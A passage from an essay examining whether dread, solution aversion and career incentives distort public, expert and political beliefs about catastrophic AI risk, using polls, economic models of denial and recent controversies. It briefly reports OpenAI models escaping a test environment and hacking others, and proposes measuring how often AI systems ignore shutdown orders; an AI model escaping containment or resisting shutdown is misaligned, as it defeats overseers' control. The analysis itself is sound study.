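It is harder to say whether dread caused the rise in ratings of catastrophic risk. The father's estimate rose after he read a story with no new argument, and a frightening headline might have the same effect. But a headline reporting that scientists fear a catastrophe is also evidence of what scientists think, so a reader who trusts the newspaper has reason to raise their estimate a little. Either explanation could account for a shift of a quarter of a point.

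The same doubt applies to a much larger shift at Harvard in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk among 89 people rose from 50% to 70% after they attended a discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. Good arguments could produce this pattern, because newcomers had the most to learn, but so could fear, if it had already worn off among the experts. The survey had no control group, and people who choose to attend such an event aren't typical of the public.

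### Polls by party and by policy

In autumn 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But people can be concerned about extinction and still think it unlikely, so a poll that measures only concern can't show whether the public overestimates or underestimates the risk.

The gap between the parties depends on the question:

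| | Democrats or liberals | Independents | Republicans or conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| See AI as a risk to society, July 2026 (University of Wisconsin–Madison) | 85% | 87% | 84% |
| Call the risks of AI "very serious", September 2026 (YouGov) | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| Are concerned that AI will end humanity, 2023 (YouGov) | 42% | – | 45% |
| Are concerned that AI will end humanity, 2026 (YouGov) | 61% | – | 44% |

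The first row, from University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), includes everyone who saw at least some risk and shows almost no gap. The second, from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), includes only the most worried and shows a wide gap. The last two rows, from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, compare liberals with conservatives. Liberals became much more worried in three years, while conservatives' level of worry hardly changed.

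Solution aversion among conservatives is one possible explanation, though they presumably disliked regulation in 2023 too, when they were as worried as liberals. Their dislike might have begun to matter only when politicians started proposing regulation. Party loyalty would also fit that timing. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies similarly in 2024, and that Republicans have since grown warmer towards them and Democrats colder, under an administration that favours deregulation.

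Many Republicans also want AI regulation, the remedy they supposedly dread. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Support depends on the measure. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% think so, but according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow development, not stop it. If solution aversion affects public belief about AI, it should be easier to find when the proposed remedy is a halt to development.

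In one set of focus groups, people accepted the remedies without accepting the danger. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions, held by a consultancy in July and August, in which participants supported six specific measures, including tests of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Warnings from the heads of AI companies did not convince the conservatives. In later sessions, participants instead heard about an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and they then found catastrophe more plausible. Dislike of the six measures can't have been the main reason for the earlier doubt. The conservatives seem to have distrusted the speakers or wanted better evidence. However, focus groups are small, and Engagious also changed other parts of the script.

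### Why fear and support for regulation go together

People who think AI is dangerous tend to support restrictions on it. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes research in which beliefs about AI's effects strongly predicted which policies people favoured. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 national survey to examine how perceived risk and trust relate to support for regulation.

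The usual explanation for a correlation between believing AI is dangerous and wanting it regulated is that people who see a danger want protection. Solution aversion would produce the same correlation, as in Campbell and Kay's climate survey. People who want regulation for other reasons, such as hostility to large companies, might also come to exaggerate the danger that justifies it.

The correlation could arise even if neither attitude affected the other. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half trust AI companies. Among those who do, 20% fear a catastrophe and 20% want strict regulation. Among those who don't, both figures are 70%. Within each half, fearful people are no more likely than anyone else to want regulation. Across the whole group, however, 265 of the 450 fearful people want it (59%), compared with 185 of the 550 who aren't fearful (34%). Differences in trust alone produce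 this 25-point gap.

Statisticians can adjust for trust if a survey measured it well, but not for causes that nobody measured. Even a perfect adjustment wouldn't show whether people's beliefs changed their policy preferences or the reverse.

Changing what people hear about AI can change the policies they want. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to different messages about AI's effects on the environment. Positive messages made people more optimistic and less supportive of regulation. This supports the ordinary explanation that beliefs about AI shape policy preferences, but people's beliefs could also respond to a proposed policy.

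### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have tested this directly by giving people the same evidence about the risks of AI and randomly varying the proposed remedy. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) came close, with a study of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read either no statement or an invented political statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

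However, the two statements differed in both forecast and remedy. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, while the optimistic one predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. Battiston and colleagues also asked people for their beliefs about employment before showing them a statement, because they were studying policy preferences and political action. Their results therefore can't show whether an unwelcome remedy makes people doubt a forecast.

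A direct test could ask people to make predictions that researchers can check. An independent laboratory might run two sets of trials measuring how often AI systems ignore shutdown orders, the second harder than the first. Participants would read the first set's results and predict the second's, which the laboratory would have already collected but not published. They would earn money for accurate predictions. They would also estimate the probability that humans lose control of AI by 2050, although researchers could not pay them for accuracy on that question.

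A week earlier, participants would have rated how much they would dislike various remedies, including a halt to AI development and independent safety standards. On the day, everyone would see the same list of proposals, so nobody could learn more than anyone else about how worried the experts were. A random draw would then decide who would receive $10,000 from the researchers if the systems ignored more than 10% of the orders in the second set of trials: a campaign for a halt, a campaign for safety standards, or nobody. The other safeguards would be the same as in the contaminated-water experiment.

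Comparing the group that drew the halt with the group that drew nothing would separate some of the explanations:

| If this is happening | Opponents of a halt predict | Supporters of a halt predict |
|---|---|---|
| Solution aversion only | Fewer ignored orders | No change |
| Motivated reasoning on both sides | Fewer ignored orders | More ignored orders |
| People take a halt as a sign of danger, despite the shared list | More ignored orders | More ignored orders |
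| The remedy doesn't affect belief | No change | No change |

The payment is a weak substitute for an actual halt, so a null result would not rule out an effect from stronger motives outside the laboratory. The experiment need not be enormous, though. If individual predictions had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 400 opponents of a halt in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift, the size of the largest effect in the orchard experiments. If participants also made a prediction at the start that correlated at 0.8 with their final one, about 150 in each group would be enough.

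## Does dread explain why some experts and officials dismiss the danger?

AI experts have seen more of the evidence than the public, but many also have more to lose if AI is dangerous, including their careers and their good opinion of their own work. Officials may dread the regulation that a real danger would seem to require. The best first-hand evidence that such motives affect belief comes from Yoshua Bengio, who dismissed the danger for years and later described how he had done so.

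### What Bengio remembers

Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Bengio says he understood the argument intellectually but had not absorbed emotionally what it meant for him and his career. He went on feeling good about his research, "somehow looking the other way". He thinks human nature leads people in this position to brush such thoughts aside or find comfort in reassuring arguments.

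The same essay gives another reason for his lack of concern. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent compared with people that he found it hard to feel threatened, and he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for failures and found some. Within a month or two it had impressed him, and by the summer of 2023 he was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

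The timing suggests that evidence mattered a great deal. Better systems threatened his self-image more, because they made it more likely that his work was contributing to something destructive. If dread had controlled his belief, he should have resisted harder in 2023, but he changed his mind within months. Dread could still have made him slower to take Russell's argument seriously. His search for ChatGPT's failures isn't evidence either way, since any careful engineer would test a new system that way.

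In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio gave emotion a larger role. He said he had not taken the arguments seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild, and that "love, not fear" had changed his course. Love may have corrected a distortion by making him examine arguments he had been avoiding, or introduced one by raising his estimate of the danger without giving him any new reason.

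We can't tell from Bengio's memories how much each cause contributed. The weakness of AI systems and the threat to his career encouraged the same belief during the same years, and people who have changed their minds may be inclined to remember their old view as blindness. Forecasts recorded before 2022 by people who knew as much as Bengio but had no career in AI would be better evidence. If those people also expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, his estimate could be explained without the threat to his career.

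### Believing that a dangerous job is safe

The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens described a similar process in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). People like to think they have chosen sensibly, so a worker who takes a hazardous job may come to believe it is safe. The belief comforts him while he can do nothing about the hazard, but it leaves him unprotected when safety equipment becomes available, because he sees no reason to buy it.

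Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worker would lose 20 units of well-being to fear in the years before the equipment exists. The equipment then costs the equivalent of 5 units and prevents accidents that would otherwise take away 20 on average. If he faces the danger, he loses 20 to fear and later pays 5 for the equipment, for a total of 25. If he persuades himself that the job is safe, he feels no fear but goes without the equipment and loses 20 on average to accidents. He is better off in denial, even if he foresees all of this. A law requiring the equipment would help him further, because he could keep his peace of mind and lose only 5. Akerlof and Dickens used similar reasoning to show how safety regulation could benefit workers who would not have bought the protection themselves.

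An AI researcher's career could follow the same course. She enters the field when its systems are weak and nobody knows how to make much stronger ones safe, so believing in the danger would be painful and of little use. Bengio recalls thinking it was difficult to design safety mechanisms for systems nobody had yet imagined. Once the systems improve, she could test them more thoroughly, delay a release or change fields, but if she still dismisses the danger, she sees no need to. She also has less reason than the worker to correct her belief, because his accident would injure him, whereas most of the harm from her work would fall on other people. Resigning would barely reduce her own risk.

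Bengio's story fits the beginning of this account better than the end, because his belief did not survive the improvement in AI.

Research on dangerous jobs gives the theory mixed support. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984) cite an earlier finding by Viscusi that workers perceived more risk in industries that were riskier, and that those who perceived a risk received extra pay for it. The finding about pay is disputed. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, agrees with the economist Peter Dorman that there is no evidence that workers demand higher wages for deadlier jobs. The finding about perception shows that workers aren't oblivious to risk, but they could still be in denial about how large it is. If every worker believed the risk was exactly half its true size, perceived and actual risk would still be perfectly correlated.

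### When colleagues look away too

Akerlof and Dickens describe self-deception by an individual worker. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) finds that denial spreads through an organisation when one person's denial makes the actual situation worse for everyone else.

In a simplified version of his model, again with invented numbers, five partners learn that their joint project is bad. Each can accept the news and stop, or deny it and continue. Each partner who continues spends 10 units of effort and eventually causes a loss of 20 units to every partner, including herself. People also feel future gains and losses in advance, at a quarter of their eventual strength. A partner in denial expects to gain 100 units from the project, so she feels 25 units of hope. A realist whose four partners all continue expects to lose 80 units, so she feels 20 units of dread.

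| One partner's choice | The other four stop | The other four carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Face the news and stop | 0 | −80 (loss) − 20 (dread) = −100 |
| Deny it and carry on | +25 (hope) − 10 (effort) − 20 (loss) = −5 | +25 (hope) − 10 (effort) − 100 (loss) = −85 |

She does better to face the news if the others stop, but to deny it if they carry on. Denial is better in the second case only because of her dread. Without it, she would end up with −80 by facing the news and −85 by denying it. A group of realists and a group in denial can therefore both be stable, although everyone ends up with 0 in the first and −85 in the second. All five saw the same news, so nobody is copying a colleague who might know better. Bénabou calls this the Mutually Assured Delusion principle. The effect reverses when other people's optimism does some good, because their denial then makes the truth easier to accept.

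In an AI company, the process might begin with a worrying test result that all the staff can read. An engineer who expects the company to pause can accept the result fairly calmly. If she expects her colleagues and their competitors to continue whatever she does, accepting it means living with a danger she can't remove, so she has more reason to explain it away. Her continued work on the system then adds slightly to the danger her colleagues face, which gives them more reason to explain it away too. Managers have the most influence because their decisions affect the staff more than the staff's decisions affect them, so in Bénabou's model both realism and denial spread from managers to staff.

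Bénabou expects collective denial to be most likely when a new and complex technology is usually profitable but has a small chance of causing disaster, and people can't easily leave. AI companies match the first part of this description. Their engineers can find other employers, but changing jobs would not protect them from a global catastrophe. Bénabou gives global warming as an example of the same kind of dependence. He also shows that worse news may shock a group out of denial, but may push a realistic group into it if the members' fates are closely tied.

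Bénabou's evidence about real organisations comes mostly from finance. Employees of the energy company Enron had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its shares, and most never sold, though they could have at almost any time before it collapsed. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns held 30% of its stock until the last day. Bénabou also cites research by Cheng and colleagues, which found that managers who turned mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. People who spend their own money this way probably believe what they tell their customers. But the managers may have believed it because optimists choose to work in mortgages, or because everyone around them had the same misleading data. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking across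 a whole firm or market.

Public statements by some AI company leaders don't look like denial. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that no amount of competitive pressure justified recklessness. These statements don't refute Bénabou's model, because it allows for realistic groups and because someone can accept that AI in general is dangerous while making excuses for their own project. But since the model allows for both denial and realism, finding either one is weak support for it.

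A sharper test would check the prediction that people with more at stake in the group are more prone to denial. Employees who joined the same company a few months apart may hold shares of very different value for reasons unrelated to their views. Researchers could pay these employees a bonus for accurately forecasting the results of safety tests, and see whether those with more valuable shares were more optimistic.

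### Doubt as a political tool

People can also express doubt they don't feel. From the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted the idea that science had not settled whether smoking causes cancer, because doubt was an argument against regulation. Fossil fuel companies later used the same strategy. ExxonMobil publicly questioned climate science that its own scientists had confirmed.

Scepticism about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, could serve the same purpose. It might even work better, because many of the experts best placed to judge the danger build the technology or work for companies that do. The uncertainty would also be hard to remove, because nobody can inspect a superintelligent system before one is built. Academics could also use such scepticism to protect their field's reputation from another round of disappointment. Early AI researchers made grand predictions that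 failed, and the British Science Research Council slashed its support for the field after a critical report in 1973.

In 2018 there were hints of such politics, but nothing on the scale of the tobacco campaign. Companies can also express concern about superintelligence to look responsible enough to regulate themselves, so self-interest can explain a company's alarm as easily as its reassurance.

A lobbyist who privately accepts the danger but denies it in public is misleading other people, which differs from solution aversion because his own belief is accurate. Some of his listeners may have a distorted belief, if they accept his argument because they dislike regulation.

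### President Trump and the "hoax"

On 14 September 2026, US President Donald Trump posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX". According to ABC News, he argued that people who wanted limits on AI had also warned about climate change, which he calls a hoax too. He also said only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

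Trump denied the danger and attacked the remedy at the same time, as one would expect from solution aversion. His point about China is an appeal to consequences if he meant it as a reason to think AI is safe, but as a reason not to regulate, it is an ordinary policy argument. His question about industry leaders does concern the evidence, but it seems to support the other side, because a warning that would cost the speaker money is usually more credible than one that would earn the speaker money. Large companies sometimes welcome rules that hurt smaller rivals, but those rules would not bankrupt the large companies.

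Dread of regulation is only one possible motive. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how Trump put fear of AI in the same category as the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking it. In Basu's analysis, Trump sees the AI boom as his own and the calls for safety as an attempt to deny him his place in history. Any of these grievances, or a calculation about votes, could have led him to write the same posts.

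Trump's statements on remedies also changed quickly. *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (Ingham, 2026) reported the day before the posts that he had played down the risks and rejected a slowdown, but said guardrails could be added. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported that by November he was telling CBS "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. He also said the risks were manageable.

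His estimate of the danger probably moved less than his words did, especially between 13 and 14 September. The change by November has at least three possible explanations. He may have found a remedy he could tolerate and so had less need to deny the problem, which would be solution aversion in reverse. New evidence may have persuaded him, or a softer position may have become more useful to him. He didn't give a probability on any of these occasions, and "manageable" could describe a small danger or a large one that he thinks the government can control.

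Officials' actions can be better evidence of what they believe than their posts. The Trump administration had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, which suggests that someone in the administration thought an AI system could be dangerous. But the ban may also reflect the strained relationship between the administration and the company that ABC News describes, and an official can worry about a model being used in cyberattacks and still think an AI takeover is a fantasy.

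Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has called the risks overblown. His company sells the chips that AI runs on, so he has a plainer motive than dread for dismissing the danger. That is a reason to look for independent arguments, but it doesn't refute his.

### Academics and the abilities of AI

Turing expected intellectuals to be especially reluctant to believe in thinking machines. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues at Boston University think something similar has happened with large language models. They argue that academics, writers and artists feel threatened by AI and so accept weak arguments against it, such as the claim that it is too unreliable for any serious intellectual work. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compared asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber.

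Kumar and colleagues cite a series of apparent double standards as evidence. Critics dwell on the models' mistakes without asking how often people make mistakes on the same tasks, and many have used only models that are years out of date. Intellectuals who once celebrated remixing and file sharing now call it theft to train a model on published work. These examples are suggestive, but Kumar and colleagues didn't measure how common they are, and the people who defended file sharing may not be the people who now object to AI. Kumar and colleagues also say that a critic's motive doesn't refute the critic's argument, and that threatened professionals may know things about their own work that outsiders miss.

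Their essay itself underestimates AI. It describes language models on their own as "incapable of cutting-edge research", which was wrong about mathematics by September 2026. The essay defends the use of AI, so dread is a poor explanation for this mistake. A reasonable judgment about one generation of models can be out of date by the next.

Mathematicians provide the clearest evidence against the theory that dread generally leads people to deny what AI can do. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They had built their reputations on solving hard problems, so they had as much reason as anyone to deny that AI could solve them too. Yet they begin by accepting that AI can solve "major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", and object instead to the consequences.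 They argue that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that hurried announcements leave no time to isolate new ideas or credit earlier work. They also fear that a flood of true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

Some of the same people had earlier urged caution about AI companies' claims. The Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians in June 2026, told policymakers "Don't believe the hype" and warned that the industry had a commercial incentive to exaggerate, The Next Web reported. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* names Terence Tao and Peter Scholze among the Leiden Declaration's supporters, and both signed the medallists' declaration three months later. They could distrust the companies' advertising and still accept results that mathematicians had examined. Coda Story describes a lecturer,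 Miek Messerschmidt, who felt both relieved and disconcerted after Anthropic's model Claude solved a problem that had stumped him, but who didn't deny what it had done.

Mathematics may be unusually resistant to wishful thinking, because anyone with the right training or software can check a proof. No one can yet check a claim about losing control of AI that way, and in the electric shock experiment, people showed more bias when patterns were vague than when they were clear. The medallists might also have protected their self-esteem by valuing understanding more once machines could solve the problems. Santoro and Monin found that people placed more value on personality and morality after reading about AI. However, mathematicians prized understanding long before AI could prove theorems, so the medallists may not have adopted a new standard.

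The declaration drew criticism from people with different interests. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections "will not age well" and argued that what counts as mathematical understanding has always changed. Nguyen works for a company that builds such systems, so a suspicious reader could find a motive there too. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding matters more than results but asked why AI should become extremely good at proving theorems and still lack the deeper abilities. Anyone who thinks that only humans will have this understanding needs to answer that question, whether or not they find their belief comforting.

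### Reasons for doubt that don't depend on dread

Many sceptics accept that advanced AI is possible and doubt only that it will transform the world soon. Vinding argues in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that even a future dominated by AI need not arrive soon or suddenly, and considers sudden change unlikely, partly because of existing trends and projections. Someone with this view could still dread the outcome and support research to prevent it. The field's early record also gives people a reason to discount confident forecasts, although recent progress has weakened that reason. Others may accept that a superintelligent system would be dangerous but expect engineers to find and fix the faults in weaker systems first. That expectation may be mistaken, but it is a claim about how the technology will develop, and evidence can count for or against it.

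A sceptical argument by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski is harder to classify. MIRI, a research institute that works on the danger, summarises his talk in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). By MIRI's account, he urged people to be sceptical of the usual assumptions about superintelligence, and doubly sceptical of the extreme claims, attitudes and policies they seem to lead to.

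Part of this reasoning is sound. If an argument leads to a claim that one has independent grounds to think false, at least one of its premises is probably false too. Extreme attitudes may also be relevant. If a belief appeals mainly to people who enjoy thinking about the apocalypse, they may not have examined it carefully. But the drawbacks of an extreme policy, such as a worldwide halt, only raise the probability of catastrophe needed to justify it, and don't affect how probable catastrophe is.

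## Does dread lead some people to exaggerate the danger?

People who warn about AI can have motives as strong as those of people who dismiss the danger. They may give higher probabilities out of caution, and they may find the danger easier to believe in if it calls for a remedy they already wanted. Their jobs, funding and reputations may come to depend on belief in the danger. News media may also spread the most frightening claims furthest, regardless of how the people who first made them felt. All four could plausibly exaggerate the danger, but most of the evidence that they affect beliefs about AI is indirect.

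### When caution gets into the number

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI do what people intend) at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans. He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Gold (2026) objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most non-technical people would take this for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one.

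Inside an AI company, a "10%" chance of catastrophe can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe.

If someone who says "10%" partly means "I don't know, and it would be terrible to be wrong", caution has raised the number, as it did for the flood adviser who thought 10% and said 18%. That person may later come to believe the higher figure. In Little and Nunnari's experiment, people assigned by chance to argue for a proposal became more supportive of it. A researcher who repeatedly defends a cautious figure in interviews might persuade himself in the same way, though nobody appears to have tested this with estimates of AI risk.

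Some people openly recommend alarm as a way to make people act. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel wrote in 2023 that "panic is necessary" because people can't deal with a threat to the whole species without "getting worked up about it and catastrophizing". Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, quote this as an example of extreme rhetoric. Anyone who follows Hoel's advice will dwell on the worst cases, and the audience may mistake that emphasis for an estimate of how likely those cases are.

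Caution can also lower people's stated estimates of the danger. A scientist who expects ridicule for a false alarm but little blame for missing a real threat has a reason to understate the risk, as Fermi did when he called 10 per cent "remote". Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's post, says in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that many executives and senior researchers at AI companies choose words for the press that "sound sensible" but express fear in private. This is one man's account, but if he is right, these people's public statements are milder than their beliefs.

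### A remedy people already wanted

Egalitarian communitarians in the geoengineering experiment found a climate article more convincing after reading a call for stricter limits on emissions. Someone who already wants to restrain technology companies, or protect their own job from software, might likewise be more willing to accept a warning about AI.

The reception of Coxon's warning is a possible example. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with similar posts by people who had left AI companies:

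| Who resigned | When | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

Lichtenberg thinks anger about data centres had already made the audience receptive. In a poll from around the time of Coxon's post, 64% of respondents said it was not good to build data centres rapidly, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. People who want to stop a data centre can use the claim that AI could end humanity as an argument against building it.

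The figures fit this explanation only loosely. Sharma resigned around the time polls first showed majority opposition to data centres, yet his post had far fewer views than Leike's, which appeared when organised opposition barely existed. Views also measure attention rather than belief. By September, the public also had more evidence. In July, two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies then signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of pacing development. Hubinger's public agreement with Coxon was further evidence of what insiders think.

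People can also support a warning because they like the remedy it proposes, without changing their beliefs about the danger. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems and warned of losing control of them. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues describe interviews in which two researchers, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, asked early signatories why they had signed. Most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. One of them, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". Anyone who assumed that all the signatories believed in the danger would have overestimated how many experts did, even if no signatory had a distorted belief.

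### Careers that depend on the danger

Weiss-Blatt uses the term "Panic-as-a-Business" for organisations that tell the public a superintelligent AI will wipe out humanity and that all resources should go towards preventing it. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues report that the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy spent nearly half a billion dollars on training and supporting people to work on the problem, and that the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, received $665.8 million from a single donor. They quote the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who says that funders strategically paid for interest in extinction risk and that it did not arise organically.

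Money on this scale surely increases the number of people who warn about AI, but that doesn't show that any of them believes in the danger more strongly than the evidence supports. A foundation concerned about AI will hire people who already worry about it, just as a cancer charity hires people who think cancer is serious. To show distortion, a researcher would need to find that the job changed their beliefs. The researcher could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant for AI safety work with those who narrowly missed one. Both groups should have similar beliefs at the start, so if the winners were more worried three years later, the career would be a likely cause. But the winners might be more worried because they had learned more about the danger, so the researcher would also have to check whether their forecasts were accurate.

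Warning about AI can also bring attention. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, said he had expected to be a tiny voice shouting into the void when he called for a shutdown of AI development in *Time* in 2023. People listened, so he "doubled down on that". The attention explains his many interviews better than it explains his belief, because he had already described human survival as unattainable in April 2022. David Krueger, an AI researcher, made a similar point about the whole field when he told Canadian members of parliament that concerns about AI go back decades, long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, according to openparliament.ca.

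Critics of the warnings also have careers that could influence their beliefs. Thierer and Barkley work for policy institutes, and their paper argues that stringent rules could prevent useful innovation. Anyone who dismissed Yudkowsky's belief because of his funding would have to dismiss theirs for the same reason.

### Frightening stories travel further

There is better evidence that frightening stories attract readers. Steve Rose, an editor at *The Guardian*, reported in 2023 that a collection of worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as one of best-case scenarios. A *Financial Times* column on "God-like AI" was the newspaper's most-read story the day it appeared. Both examples fit the old newspaper saying "If it bleeds, it leads," but Weiss-Blatt and colleagues chose them to support their argument.

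Details that would make a story less frightening can disappear as people retell it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) discusses a popular story about OpenAI's model GPT-4, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others have repeated. OpenAI's own report on the model had already told it in almost the same way, leaving out the prompts and human interventions that had helped produce the model's behaviour.

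In 2023, Harari and two co-authors asked readers of *The New York Times* to imagine boarding a plane that half its engineers think has a 10% chance of crashing. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* criticised them for basing the comparison on a single survey, in which only about 150 researchers answered the question about extinction. The criticism is fair, because engineers have thousands of earlier flights to draw on and AI researchers have nothing comparable. But a small survey can be wrong in either direction, so its size doesn't show that the figure was too high.

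Repetition can then make a claim seem more credible than it is. Lichtenberg describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim plausible because they keep hearing it, and repeat it to others. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 100 million views don't make Coxon's warning more or less credible than Sharma's.

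### Technopanic

In 2013, Thierer defined a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology or medium. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues apply the term to AI, but say that the label does not mean the technology is harmless and that many critics of AI have made level-headed arguments. They object to appeals to fear that crowd out discussion and lead politicians to adopt harmful rules.

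They list several signs of technopanic in a piece of writing: quasi-religious language, repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping regulation, and indifference to the drawbacks of what the writer proposes. Such indifference is a real fault in a policy argument, but none of these signs shows that a warning is false. A reader who treats a call for sweeping regulation as a sign of panic comes close to solution aversion.

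### Warnings as marketing

Other critics think AI companies talk about extinction to make their products look powerful. The AI researcher François Chollet, then at Google, said that if you want people to think your work is powerful, "it's a good idea to make them fear it". Ryan Calo, a law professor, wrote in Undark in 2023 that "doomsaying is great marketing". Calo thought most of the experts who signed a statement on extinction that year were sincere. But he suspected that they also benefited, because talking about a distant threat costs a company less than fixing bias, surveillance or lost jobs.

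Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts AI executives with tobacco companies, which asked for more research whenever regulation threatened. He argues that the executives instead point to future catastrophes so that politicians neglect present harm. As evidence, he notes that executives who called for a pause in 2023 did not pause, that the president of the European Commission repeated the language of extinction that September, and that months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This sequence is suggestive, but other lobbying could have produced the same result.

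Weiss-Blatt and colleagues think the warnings have had the opposite effect. They report that there were over 90 AI bills in American state legislatures by midsummer 2023 and nearly 600 by April 2024, and they blame panic for the push towards regulation. The effect may differ between Europe and the United States, but a company could hardly count on a strategy that brings strict rules in one place and weak ones in another.

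Weiss-Blatt's description of "AI Panic Marketing" can be used to test the idea. In her account, a company presents its AI as godlike and then advertises how much it is spending to tame it. OpenAI's July 2023 announcement fits well, because it warned that superintelligence could cause extinction and promised 20% of the company's computing power to solve the problem. Hubinger's post fits badly. He wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", a few weeks before the company hoped to sell shares to the public. Commentators called the post either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing, and a theory compatible with both descriptions doesn't explain much.

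The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that money is the main motive. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the companies could stop developing the most hazardous systems, agents that run for days unsupervised with hacking tools, at almost no cost to their projected revenue. He guesses that they continue because they believe superintelligence will either save or destroy the world. Newport doesn't believe that such agents can become superintelligent on their own, but he still wants the companies to stop developing them.

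Like the lobbyist who denied a danger he privately accepted, executives who exaggerate one to sell a product are misleading other people, not themselves.

### Warnings as status anxiety

Harper (2024), in *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, compares today's fears with those of the 1920s, when Winston Churchill, H. G. Wells and others worried about the end of civilisation. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money quotes his explanation that such panics come from "the elite's anxiety about maintaining its privilege" while society changes. Calo also explains the fears in terms of status, but says that the danger makes the people closest to AI seem more important.

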